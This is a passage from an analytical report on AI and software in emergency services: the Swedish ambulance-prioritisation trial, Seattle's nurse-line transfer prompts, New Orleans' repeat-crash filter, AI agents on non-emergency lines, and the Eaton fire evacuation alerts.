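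Dispatchers may also have been pursuing a somewhat different goal. The model tended to favour patients with breathing difficulty, infection or fever, and elderly people with general complaints, more than dispatchers did. Breathing problems and fever directly affect the vital signs that make up NEWS. Someone with a broken hip may be in severe pain and still have a low score, so a dispatcher who sent the ambulance there first would usually count as wrong. The measure also counts all mistakes equally, whether the patients' scores differed by one point or ten.

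Dispatchers had already excluded from the trial situations in which distance, cold or the presence of health staff should determine the choice. A centre that made the advice binding for every shortage would also apply it to those situations, which the 72.2% estimate doesn't cover.

### Confidence colours

The Swedish display rated the model's confidence separately for each comparison, which the labels in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment did not do. The ratings were informative, since dispatchers who always followed the advice would have been right in 78.5% of the high-confidence situations and 67.4% of the low-confidence ones.

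Yet the colours hardly affected whether they followed the advice. They did so in 81.7% of high-confidence situations and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Overriding the model's advice mattered mainly when the mark was red, indicating high confidence. In another post hoc analysis, Spangler and colleagues estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had followed the model in every high-confidence situation and kept their actual choices in the others. The sickest patient would have come first in 71.8% of situations, compared with 72.2% under full compliance. So of the 3.9 percentage points lost to overrides, about 3.5 came from overruling red advice and only 0.4 from overruling orange advice. When the model's confidence was low, the dispatchers' choices were about as good as the model's.

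The published percentages imply only about 50 overrides of red advice, so the exact split is uncertain. The split still suggests a more specific remedy than telling dispatchers to trust the software more. A centre could ask them to get a second opinion before overruling red advice but let them overrule orange advice without one. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule in dispatch.

It is unclear why the colours failed. Both marked a recommended patient, and dispatchers could easily have taken red to mean that the patient was very sick, rather than that there was high confidence in the model's recommendation. They may also not have known how much more accurate the red advice was. Displaying the two accuracy rates as numbers might work better, although the trial provides no evidence on that.

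Dispatchers may have become less likely to follow the advice over time. Spangler and colleagues estimated that the odds of compliance fell by about 2% a month, though the trend was not significant (P = .07). At that rate, compliance would have fallen from roughly 87% to 73% over 46 months, but the trial was too small to tell whether this happened. The researchers also found no sign that dispatchers learned from the visible advice and became more accurate when it was hidden.

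### Protecting patients and monitoring the model

The researchers limited the possible harm mainly by choosing which patients to include. They excluded Priority 1 patients, so bad advice could not delay an ambulance for someone whom a nurse had judged to be in immediate danger. They also excluded patients whom the nurses referred elsewhere, so the software could not leave anyone without an ambulance altogether. Because of these exclusions, the trial provides little evidence of how the tool would perform where a correct ranking matters most.

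Spangler and colleagues report that a data monitoring committee watched for incidents and found none. A June 2023 copy of the registry entry on mayo.trials.co lists no such committee, and the published paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The committee also monitored the model for drift, or gradual loss of accuracy, by tracking how closely the risk scores matched patients' later NEWS, without looking at which group the patients were in. The researchers had frozen the model at the start of the trial, but the committee saw signs of decline early on, so the researchers retrained it on newer data on 1 December 2021. They retrained it again on 1 June 2024, when Västmanland joined. They changed nothing else about the model and published both dates.

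Dispatchers therefore used three versions of the model, so the results don't show how it would have performed over four years without maintenance. After the updates, the researchers found no steady decline in the correlation between risk scores and NEWS. But slow drift remains possible, because their confidence interval included declines of up to about 0.01 a month, which would be a serious loss over the 30 months between the two updates.

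Using NEWS as the main outcome also guarded against a misleading result. If the researchers had used only the four outcomes in the model's training data, the model would have had an advantage over dispatchers with a different idea of who needs an ambulance most. Crews also record the vital signs used to calculate NEWS before most of those outcomes occur, and they did not know which group a patient was in. NEWS was not fully independent of the model, though, because the researchers had chosen the 4:2:1:1 weights to make the model's score behave like NEWS.

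The researchers also checked whether the model misjudged particular groups. Once they took the risk score into account, age and sex did not help to predict NEWS. Two of the 41 complaint types, fever and breathing difficulty, did help, but about two would be expected to do so by chance. The trial excluded children and anyone without a valid Swedish personal identity number, which left out many visitors and recent arrivals.

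### How strong the evidence is

The main result is sensitive to how the researchers filled in missing data. Between 11% and 14% of the values for each vital sign were missing from the ambulance records, and about 4% to 5% were still missing after the researchers added hospital data. They filled the gaps by multiple imputation, in which software draws plausible values at random, repeats the process (ten times in this trial) and combines the results. The draws depend on a starting number called a seed, and Spangler and colleagues report that changing the seed alone could make the main result significant or not significant. They ask readers not to treat the P value as a pass-or-fail test.

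The researchers also departed from their protocol, which called for the median of five imputations. They judged that using the median could produce too many false positives, so they used a stricter method. The stricter method counts in their favour, as does writing the main analysis on made-up data before extracting the real outcomes.

Some dispatchers seem to have tried to get around the randomisation. The researchers expected this and programmed the server to keep the same patients in the same group if someone pressed the button again, but a dispatcher could still get a new random assignment by adding another patient. Of 1,845 randomised situations, the researchers excluded 350, nearly all because dispatchers had started a new comparison with some of the same patients before sending an ambulance. The advice had at first been hidden in 200 of the 350, more than chance would readily explain.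 If dispatchers repeated the comparison when they most wanted help, the group without advice may have lost some of its hardest cases, which would make the tool look less useful than it was. The remaining patients were similar in age and sex in both groups, and Spangler and colleagues think serious bias is unlikely.

The researchers excluded another 250 situations because a patient declined to take part. An ethics board had allowed them to enrol patients first and write to them afterwards, since nobody could ask for consent while choosing where to send an ambulance. One refusal excluded the whole situation, because the set of patients to compare was no longer complete. Those who refused resembled those who stayed, so the refusals mainly made the trial smaller.

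The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 usable ones so that the trial could go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping for that reason is less worrying than stopping because the results look good. The plan itself was a bigger problem. In a pilot, dispatchers had chosen correctly 65.3% of the time, and a simulation suggested that the model would do so 70.3% of the time. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference is:

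Situations per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.653 and p₂ = 0.703, this gives 7.84 × 0.4354 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,365 situations per group, or 2,730 in total. The published paper gives only "n ≈ 1,500", which would be ample for each group but was evidently the total. The registry entry reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes 1,500 situations divided between the two groups, and the 2023 copy on mayo.trials.co lists an expected enrolment of 2,700 patients, far too few for 3,000 situations. The researchers may have mistaken the figure for one group for the total, though they do not say so.

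The trial would have had about a 55% chance of detecting the expected difference with 1,500 situations, but with 1,245 the chance was slightly below 50%. A difference had to exceed about 5 points to reach significance in a trial of that size, so a significant result was likely to overstate the benefit if the true effect was as expected or smaller. The data are compatible with anything from practically no improvement to one of about 11 points.

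There are still reasons to think the tool helped. The model's estimated accuracy with full compliance was 72.2%, close to the 70.3% the simulation had predicted, and dispatchers followed most of its advice. If a model is more accurate than the dispatchers and they usually do what it recommends, their decisions should improve, though the size of the improvement is much less certain.

It is also unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. All but 139 of the situations came from Uppsala, and the model depends on a question program that only a few Swedish regions use. Spangler and colleagues suggest that the benefit could be larger in centres where call-takers are not nurses, because those call-takers would probably decide less accurately without the model. But they might also write less useful notes for the model and be less able to notice its mistakes. A trial of 2,730 situations would take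 Uppsala and Västmanland about five years at the rate they supplied usable ones.

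## AI in American 911 centres: Seattle and New Orleans

Seattle and New Orleans routinely use AI in handling 911 calls, whereas the dispatchers in Copenhagen and Sweden were taking part in trials. Seattle's software suggests which medical callers could speak to a nurse instead of getting an ambulance straight away, and a dispatcher decides. In New Orleans, software questions some callers before any call-taker does, but only under conditions the 911 agency set in advance.

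### Seattle's nurse line

The Seattle Fire Department launched a nurse line in February 2022 for 911 callers with minor medical problems (Seattle Fire Department, 2022). American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs it from Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange an online consultation, send an Uber to take the caller to a clinic, or order an ambulance, according to *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026).

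The software comes from Corti, the company whose cardiac arrest alerts Copenhagen tested. Beekman's *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026), an investigation for The Seattle Times, reports that the department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019. At first it used the AI only to check completed calls, because its own staff could review only a small share of them. In December 2023 it switched on live prompts. The software now listens to every 911 medical call and suggests a transfer on the dispatcher's screen when it classes a caller as suitable for the nurse line. The department pays Corti about $260,000 a year.

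Fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council in September 2026 that the message depends on the caller's words, pace and tone. The model in the Copenhagen trial used only words and was designed to detect a single condition, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well this software identifies patients who can safely wait.

### More transfers, but no more consistency

In a 2024 press release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% rise in calls sent to the nurse line. The department corrected this to 32% in May 2026, Beekman reports. AMR counted about 7,400 transfers in 2024, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance*. If the 32% compares 2024 with the year before, the increase was about 1,800 calls:

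Extra transfers = 7,400 − 7,400 / 1.32 ≈ 1,800

The prompts may not have caused all of these. The nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, and dispatchers might have used it more anyway as they got to know it.

Corti says the increase was in line with the department's protocols. If so, dispatchers had previously been sending ambulances to some callers they could have transferred under those protocols. But a dispatcher can follow the protocols correctly and still transfer someone who is seriously ill, because she has only the caller's description to rely on.

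The department introduced the prompts to make dispatchers more consistent, because some were transferring callers to the nurse line more often than others. Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that dispatchers had not become more consistent. Suppose one dispatcher transfers 4% of callers and another transfers 8%. If the prompts raise both rates by about a third, to 5.3% and 10.6%, the nurse line gets about a third more calls, but the second dispatcher is still twice as likely as the first to transfer a caller.

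At the same symposium, Sayre said that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. The rise in transfers suggests that dispatchers respond to the prompts, which the Copenhagen trial could not show for its alerts. But the rise is not evidence that the extra callers were safe to transfer, and in May 2026 the department had no figures to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes. The department would need such figures to judge the risk of using the prompts on sicker patients. In September, officials told the council that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme, but did not immediately give details.

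### The dispatcher's decision

The department's main defence is that dispatchers remain in charge. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, told Beekman that they have ultimate authority over every call and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. The lack of a penalty makes it easier for dispatchers to disagree with the AI, but Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a non-profit organisation, warned that incentives to agree with it could erode this protection.

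A dispatcher may still feel pressure to accept a prompt, because each transfer to the nurse line helps keep a unit free. Scoggins told the council that the line exists because the department has a limited number of units to send out.

A wrong prompt in Seattle is also more dangerous than a false alarm was in Copenhagen. Following a false alarm sent an ambulance to someone who did not need it, but following a wrong prompt delays care for someone who may need it badly. If the software misses a caller who could have gone to the nurse, the usual result is one unnecessary ambulance journey. A cautious design would therefore show a prompt only when the software rates a caller as very likely to be suitable for the nurse, even though it would then miss many suitable callers.

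The nurse is a second check because she can order an ambulance for a caller who turns out to be seriously ill, but that ambulance may be slow. In 2022 the department changed AMR's contract to exempt ambulances ordered by nurses from the city's time standards, and the city stopped tracking how long they take. Beekman reports that some patients can wait hours. Some other cities with nurse lines have kept both the standards and the tracking.

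Scoggins told the council that the transferred calls "are now out of our system", and KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that he acknowledged a gap in oversight. Without knowing what happens to those calls, dispatchers have little chance to learn which transfers were mistakes, and the department cannot tell whether dispatchers are right to follow the prompts. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants the city to track how long transferred callers wait. AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025, so it would have to agree.

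### A death before the prompts

In 2022, Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911, and the department transferred her to the nurse line. According to a lawsuit by her estate, she called 911 back several times, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, and died without receiving care. EMS1 reported that the city and AMR denied the allegations, partly because it was unclear when she had died and whether the wait had killed her. AMR settled the suit in the summer of 2026.

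The department did not switch on the live prompts until December 2023, so they did not affect her case. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless lists a wrongful death lawsuit among the things the software contributed to. Any count of deaths from AI that relies on this entry will therefore be wrong.

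Hogan's case is still relevant to the prompts because they send more people to the same nurse line under the same relaxed standards. The city cannot tell whether her wait was unusual, since it does not collect the data.

### Disclosure and public review

Seattle does not tell 911 callers that software is analysing what they say, and when Beekman investigated in 2026, the department's website did not mention it either. Corti publicised its work in Seattle, and the department demonstrated the technology to visitors from the Coast Guard, Dallas, Alaska and Taiwan, so people in the industry could easily have known about it. The Urbanist, a local news site, also named Corti among the city's AI pilots, but few callers are likely to have come across any of this.

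The case for telling callers about the prompts is stronger after a call than at the start. Telling them at the start would take a few seconds and give them little choice, since they have no other emergency number to call. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues that a person wrongly sent out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. A family that does not know about the prompts cannot ask whether one appeared during the call.

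Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. It also requires the city's chief technology officer to send the council an equity assessment every year (Seattle Information Technology, *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report*, 2025). The fire department has used the review process for other equipment (Seattle Fire Department, *Emergency Response Aerial Technology*), but the city had not assessed its use of Corti under the ordinance.

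Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer who directs a legal clinic at the University of Washington, told Beekman he did not know how the department could avoid a review. One could argue that the software adds little surveillance because 911 centres have long recorded their calls, but Hutson thinks AI analysis complicates the matter.

Before the department signed up for live AI analysis of callers' voices, a technology officer in the city government warned it in a 2019 memo that AI could treat callers differently because of their accents, disabilities or race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). She recommended precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but these "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). When the memo became public in November 2026, experts called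 on the department to suspend the AI until it had completed a public evaluation.

The worry about accents is reasonable, since Copenhagen's model missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke another language or a heavy dialect. Automatic transcription in emergency services had for years been the "nightmare example" used by Emily Bender, a computational linguist who lives in Seattle, according to her newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In Seattle, the dangerous mistake would be for the software to miss the words that made a call serious and then suggest the nurse line. The department could check for this by comparing how often prompts were wrong for callers with different accents and for callers who needed an interpreter.

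The city has been more open about a less risky use of Corti's software. In a pilot scheduled to begin in August 2026, ambulance crews will use it to transcribe their conversations with patients. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) says that crews will tell patients beforehand and will not use the software if a patient objects. Crews will correct the transcript, then check the details a language model extracts from it, before copying anything into the medical record. The assessment does not cover the 911 prompts, which can affect whether a crew is sent. According to the assessment, Corti is also expected to help analyse the pilot's results, so it would be helping to evaluate its own product.

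### The New Orleans crash filter

In August 2026 many Americans read the false claim that New Orleans was replacing its 911 call-takers with AI. The story began with a Shreveport Times article, Tyler's *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls* (2026), whose full headline ended "instead of a human". The article contradicted its headline by reporting that the AI would only direct emergency calls to a human dispatcher. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). The Shreveport Times later corrected its article and apologised, according to Orleans Parish Communication District's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026).

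The district, which runs the city's 911 centre, was already testing the tool by July 2024 (Wood, 2024, *New Orleans 911 is triaging emergency calls with AI*).

One crash can prompt many calls, so the district uses software from Carbyne to filter out repeat reports. According to Tyler's corrected article, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026), the software answers a call only if the centre has already notified responders of a reported crash, all call-takers are busy, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash.

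The software tells the caller that she has reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether she is calling about the accident at that location. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns her to the queue for a human. If she says yes, the software explains that the centre knows about the accident. It asks her to stay on the line if she was involved or has more information, and says she may otherwise hang up. The centre keeps a recording either way.

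Nobody approves what the software tells a caller, so there is no human in the loop. There is probably little human-on-the-loop supervision either, because the software runs only when every call-taker is busy. The district oversees it through limits set beforehand. It restricts which calls the software may answer and what it may ask, and makes a human the default for anyone who does not clearly say yes. These limits still apply when the centre is too busy for a supervisor to pay attention to the software.

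The limits also reduce the harm from most mistakes. A caller who reaches the software would otherwise be waiting for a call-taker, so if she has a different emergency, she is delayed only by the few seconds it takes to say so. This assumes she keeps her place in the queue, which the district's explanation does not make clear.

### How the filter could miss a new emergency

Suppose a man collapses in a café 150 metres from a crash, and his wife calls 911 while every call-taker is busy. If she says she isn't calling about the crash, starts describing his symptoms or says nothing, she returns to the queue. A commenter quoted by TechSpot worried about callers who have to be discreet and pretend to order a pizza. The district's rule would return them to the queue too.

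The software could lose the wife's call if it registered a yes and she then hung up. She might say yes before she understood the question, or the software might mishear her, especially if she had a strong accent. But someone whose husband has just collapsed is unlikely to hang up because a recorded-sounding voice tells her she can.

The system may be more likely to lose a report from a caller who answers honestly. For example, a driver might see a second collision around the corner from the first. When the software asks about an accident nearby, she assumes it means the one she has just seen, says yes and hangs up. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers nearly 13 hectares (π × 200² ≈ 126,000 square metres), which can include several streets in a city centre. Errors in a phone's reported location could bring in callers from further away.

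Another caller may know something new about the same crash, such as that one of the cars has begun to smoke or a passenger has stopped responding. The software invites callers with further information to stay on the line. But callers don't know what the centre has already heard, so they may wrongly assume their information isn't new, whereas a call-taker could ask them what they know.

The number of emergencies the filter loses depends on three quantities:

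Lost reports = calls filtered × share with something new × share of those callers who say yes and hang up

If 5% of 1,000 filtered calls contained something new, and 4% of those callers said yes and hung up, the filter would lose two reports. These percentages are invented, and the district would have to measure the real ones.

The district was using AI on 1 January 2025, when a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. The first two people to ring 911 reached an AI agent, which transferred them to a call-taker. The centre classified the attack as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds, according to The Times-Picayune (2026). A human call-taker could easily have made the same mistake from the first few words of such a call.

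It is less clear why the software answered those two calls at all. Under the district's stated conditions, it should take a call only when someone has already reported a crash nearby. An unrelated crash may have occurred in the area, or the conditions may have been looser at the time.

The wrong label could have done more damage if it had lasted longer. Once the centre had recorded a crash and notified responders, the filter would have applied to calls from the same block whenever all call-takers were busy, and the software would have asked callers whether they were calling about the accident. Some who had seen the driver aim for the crowd might have said yes and hung up without giving the detail that would have corrected the record.

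The Times-Picayune also reports that callers are not explicitly told they are speaking to AI, although the voice is obviously not human. Telling them would be useful because a caller who knows she is talking to software may be less likely to assume that it has understood everything she said before "yes".

### AI agents on non-emergency lines

Other centres use AI agents that hold longer conversations, usually on a separate non-emergency number. Beekman reports that Snohomish and Kitsap counties, near Seattle, recently introduced them. In August, Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported that Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts planned a phased launch of a multilingual agent. In October, Ankeney's *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported that an agent called Ashley would answer the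 police non-emergency line in Boulder, Colorado.

*Snohomish 911 now using AI to field calls* describes a test call to Snohomish County's AI agent, which comes from the Seattle start-up Aurelian. Journalists reported a car parked in a fire lane. The agent asked for a name, an address and some details, then told them a dispatcher would review the call and follow up if needed. The call took about three minutes.

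In that call, a person took over after the caller had hung up, which is soon enough for a parked car. If the caller had said the driver was slumped over the wheel, the agent would have needed to transfer the call at once. A safe handover rule would also have to cover callers who ask for a person and callers the agent cannot understand.

New Orleans can write a simple rule because its software uses one question and accepts one answer. An agent that takes open-ended reports has to detect emergencies that callers may not have recognised. People who ring a non-emergency number usually think their problem is minor, and some will be wrong. Staff who review the report later may spot the mistake, but the response will already have been delayed.

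Without the AI agent, callers to non-emergency lines often wait a long time for a human. Max Keenan, Aurelian's co-founder, says waits can reach 40 minutes because the same staff also answer 911. If the agent recognises emergencies reliably, someone who calls the non-emergency line with an emergency might get help sooner by speaking to it than by waiting in the queue.

### What a trial could have measured

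Before switching on the prompts, Seattle could have run a silent trial, with the software analysing live calls but its prompts hidden from dispatchers. Dispatchers would still have sent ambulances to many of the callers the software flagged for transfer to a nurse, and the crews' examinations would have shown how many of those callers were seriously ill. This is much harder to find out once the prompts are live, because no crew examines a patient who takes a nurse's advice and stays at home. Beekman describes the department's earlier use of the AI on completed calls, but no silent trial of the prompts.

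The department could have found out how dispatchers responded by showing the prompts in a randomly chosen half of the calls that triggered them, as Copenhagen did with its alerts, and it still could. Introducing the prompts to a few dispatchers at a time might also have revealed early on that the prompts were not making dispatchers more consistent.

Any such study would need many calls, because serious mistakes may be rare. If researchers find no serious mistakes in n calls, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If they followed all 1,800 or so extra transfers from one year and found no seriously ill patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600, or about three patients a year.

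New Orleans could not have run a complete silent trial, because the software's output is a question to the caller. But the district could have marked the calls that met the software's conditions, let call-takers answer them as usual and counted how many contained something new. It could then have let the software ask its question and had staff call back everyone who said yes and hung up. Staff would have had to wait until the rush passed, so this second step would have measured the software's mistakes without preventing all the harm from them.

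Both cities could also look for harm in records that they or their contractors should have:

| Record | What it could show in Seattle | What it could show in New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| Software logs | When a prompt appeared and whether the dispatcher followed it | Who answered yes, and whether they hung up |
| Later 911 calls | Transferred patients who rang again | New reports from near the crash in the next half hour |
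| Ambulance records | How long patients waited, and how ill they were when a crew arrived | Injuries or incidents that nobody had recorded when the filter was running |
| Hospital and death records | Admissions and deaths soon after a transfer | Patients whose treatment began late because a report did not reach a call-taker |

Seattle would need to obtain AMR's data on waiting times and link it to hospital records. According to AMR figures reported by Firehouse, about 14% of transfers in 2024, or roughly 1,040, ended with a ride-share trip to an emergency room. AMR considers this a good option for people who do not need an ambulance, and such a trip is not proof of a mistake. It would be more useful to know how many of these patients the hospital admitted, and whether the share was higher among those whose transfer followed a prompt.

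New Orleans has an easier task because it keeps the recordings. An independent reviewer could listen to a random sample of calls that ended after the caller said yes and compare them with what the centre knew at the time.

It is unclear whether any American centre has published how many of the callers its software diverted had emergencies. The figures from Jeffcom and Monterey County cover only workload. The district in New Orleans calls its filter "a success", but its explanation in the corrected Shreveport Times article includes no error rate. The University of Washington's evaluation could provide the first such evidence for Seattle, if it follows patients after the transfer and the city publishes the results.

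## Evacuation alerts in the 2025 Eaton fire

In Seattle and New Orleans, software influences which callers get help and how soon. In the Eaton fire in Los Angeles County, software stored the evacuation zones and carried the alerts to residents' phones, but people made every decision about whom to warn and when.

The fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January 2025 in the mountains above Altadena, a community north of Pasadena. It killed 19 people. All but one died west of Lake Avenue, which runs north to south through Altadena, according to LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds ‘no failure’ by officials*. The first evacuation order for that area went out at 3:25 a.m., more than nine hours after the fire started.

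### From a crew's radio to a resident's phone

The county sent its alerts with software from Genasys. An operator selected evacuation zones on a map, and the software sent a message to the mobile phones inside them. The message could be an evacuation order, which is mandatory, or a warning, which is not.

Evacuation alerts were based on reports from fire crews and sheriff's deputies, who told an operations chief in the field what they saw. The chief kept incident command informed. Incident command, a joint team from the fire department, the sheriff's department and other agencies, decided which zones to evacuate. From about 9 p.m. it was based at the Rose Bowl stadium in Pasadena. A representative of the county's Office of Emergency Management worked beside the team and phoned or texted the list of zones to a colleague at the emergency operations centre, who selected the zones in Genasys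 and sent the alert.

This relay took 20 to 30 minutes during the January fires, according to Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025), which summarises a review by the consulting firm McChrystal Group. The county's previous system had taken 30 to 60 minutes. The county had signed the contract for the new software only in November, and four employees had trained on it. One person sent the alerts for all three major fires burning in the county that night, according to Toohey and Jarvie's *Human error likely in delayed evacuation alerts for deadly Calif. wildfire*. Power cuts and problems with phone masts also made it harder for alerts to reach residents.

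### The night of 7 January

High winds grounded all aircraft at 6:45 p.m., half an hour after the fire started. Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) explains that most fire agencies initially depend on aircraft to learn where a fire is and where it is heading. Without aircraft, commanders had to deal with the fire wherever it came down from the mountains.

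The first alert, sent at 6:48 p.m., advised people in 12 zones to be alert. Orders followed at 7:26 p.m. for seven zones, and at 9:00 p.m. for zones immediately east of Lake Avenue. Commanders thought this left a large buffer. A 1993 fire in the same mountains had initially spread east, and the Eaton fire also spread east for hours, destroying houses in Kinneloa Mesa and Sierra Madre. The land west of Eaton Canyon had not burned since the 1930s, and the state's maps did not classify Altadena as a high-hazard area, according to Los Angeles County's summary of the McChrystal review.

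The table lists the main events west of Lake Avenue. The times come from Citygate and the county's summary, except the last, which comes from Toohey and Jarvie.

| Time | West of Lake Avenue |
|---|---|
| 10:50 p.m. | First reports of fire, at locations where inspectors later listed no damaged building |
| 11:49 p.m. | A fire department battalion chief reports a building on fire |
| 12:55 a.m. | A deputy reports a house on fire, the first that damage records confirm |
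| About 1:00 a.m. | Deputies begin evacuating people from northern streets |
| 2:18 a.m. | Commanders hear on the radio that the fire is moving west, and start choosing zones |
| 2:33 a.m. | A police officer reports an entire street on fire |
| About 3:00 a.m. | Commanders tell emergency management staff to send the orders |
| 3:25 a.m. | The order goes out to 12 Altadena zones |
| 5:13 a.m. | Satellite data show the main fire front one block west of the avenue |
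| Almost 6:00 a.m. | Some south-western neighbourhoods get their first order |

The order went out two and a half hours after the first confirmed house fire. That delay had three parts:

Before commanders began choosing zones: 12:55 to 2:18 = 83 minutes

Choosing the zones: 2:18 to about 3:00 = 42 minutes

Passing on the list and sending the alert: about 3:00 to 3:25 = 25 minutes

Human decisions and relays therefore took about 67 minutes once commanders knew of the danger, but most of the delay came before they knew.

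Others did know, since deputies were already evacuating people from streets that had no evacuation order. Toohey and Jarvie write that it is unclear whether the deputies failed to report this or commanders failed to act on it. The operations chief was busy matching engines to addresses and had little time to ask why more of the addresses were on the other side of Lake Avenue. The dispatch centre had no free crews to send, so from about 10:15 p.m. it had been forwarding 911 calls from the fire area to the chief. Between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m. crews and deputies were dealing with about 30 separate building fires, or a new request every two minutes.

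### How late the order was

The order went out an hour and 48 minutes before the main fire front crossed Lake Avenue, as Citygate and the fire department emphasise. But wind carried embers far ahead of the front, where they started spot fires, and houses in some streets were burning long before either the order or the front arrived. The position of the main front was therefore the wrong measure of when people in those streets were in danger.

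California's state auditor instead measured how far the fire was from a zone when the alert went out. MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports that nine groups of zones in the Eaton fire got an alert only once the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived. All 19 deaths occurred in those nine groups.

The auditors did not establish that late or missing alerts contributed to any death. Most of the 31 people killed in the Eaton fire and the Palisades fire, which started the same day, were over 50 or had potential disabilities, and some might have been unable to leave however early the order came. But people who need a long time to leave also benefit most from an early alert. Crews began evacuating a retirement home two blocks west of Lake Avenue at about 4:00 a.m., and it took several hours because many residents had to be carried down stairs.

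### Two reviews for the county

The county's elected Board of Supervisors commissioned McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) to examine the alert system as a whole. The review found a series of weaknesses rather than a single point of failure. Policies were unclear and contradictory about who had the authority to issue warnings and orders. The Office of Emergency Management had 37 full-time employees, and the sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies. The county's *LA County Releases After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* adds that the reviewers interviewed 147 people, found "outdated policies, inconsistent practices and communications vulnerabilities", and did not set out to assign blame.

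The fire department asked Citygate, another consulting firm, for a narrower investigation of the reported three-hour delay in ordering west Altadena to evacuate. Citygate interviewed 14 people, compared their accounts with phone records, dispatch logs and satellite maps, and published its report in May 2026. It concluded that there was "no failure by Incident Command" to request the orders sooner, and that commanders could not reasonably have done so.

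The two reviews conflict less than it appears from their headlines, because commanders may have decided reasonably on the information they had, while the county was at fault for a system that gave them so little. Citygate itself recommended that a specialist with no command duties gather information during dangerous fires and advise commanders on whether their strategy is working.

Citygate makes a stronger case about what commanders knew than about what they could have known. Its timeline includes the battalion chief's report of a burning building west of Lake Avenue at 11:49 p.m. The Los Angeles Times article *OFFICIALS KNEW WEST ALTADENA AT RISK HOURS EARLIER* describes another timeline report, which records fire spreading west as early as 9:30 p.m. and several radio calls from 10:22 p.m. about fire moving towards Lake Avenue. Citygate replies that falling power lines probably started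 many of the fires in Altadena before midnight, so those fires did not show that the main fire was coming. This is a fair point about forecasting but a less convincing reason not to warn people, since a house fire in hurricane-force wind threatens the neighbours whatever started it.

Citygate was also not fully independent. The fire department requested a review of its own commanders' decisions, and the county's lawyers, who hired the firm, directed that its work be confidential and legally privileged.

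### The messages before midnight

The sharpest dispute concerns a phone call at about 11:24 p.m. McChrystal had reported that fire department field staff remembered suggesting, a little before midnight, that evacuation orders cover the foothills of Altadena and extend west to La Cañada. Incident command staff did not remember this. If the suggestion reached them, it came almost four hours before the order went out.

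Citygate found that the operations chief texted the incident commander just after the call, asking him to add two zones, both in Sierra Madre, on the eastern side of the fire. The texts ended "All along the foothill". Citygate concluded that the call had been about Sierra Madre. The two men spoke by phone five more times over the next few hours, and Citygate found no sign that either raised west Altadena.

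McChrystal Group then amended its *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) to say that the texts "do not confirm" a discussion of Altadena or La Cañada. The amendment keeps both the field staff's recollection and the commanders' contrary one, and changes none of the review's findings or recommendations. The amended reading seems safer, because texts about two zones cannot establish everything said in a six-minute call.

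The same messages suggest that the people who had asked for the alerts were slow to learn that they had gone out. The commander replied at 11:31 p.m. that the two zones were "In the queue at OEM", the emergency management office, but the order for both had gone out at 11:08 p.m. Evidently neither the operations chief nor the commander was looking at an up-to-date map of who had been told to leave.

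### Residents and later investigations

Zaire Calvin, whose sister died in the fire, told LAist that Citygate's report felt like another "slap in the face" and that it again mostly blamed unprecedented conditions. Marisol Espino, who grew up in west Altadena, told Toohey and Jarvie that her family left around 9 p.m. without any order. Some neighbours who waited for an order barely got out, and others did not.

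West Altadena has a higher concentration of Black and Latino families than the east, and Espino said its residents had long felt overlooked. Citygate found no sign that race, age or income had influenced the evacuation zones or officials' decisions, but the two sides of Lake Avenue still got very different amounts of notice.

State investigators have been more critical than Citygate. A 724-page report for the governor by the Fire Safety Research Institute, published in October 2026, affirmed key failures by the city and county to plan, communicate and respond, according to MyNewsLA's *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response to Jan 2025* (2026). The report also concluded that the fires overwhelmed a system never designed for a wind-driven fire of this kind, a finding stressed in Becker's *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds* (2026).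 The state attorney general has also opened an investigation, according to Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*.

### The alert that went to the whole county

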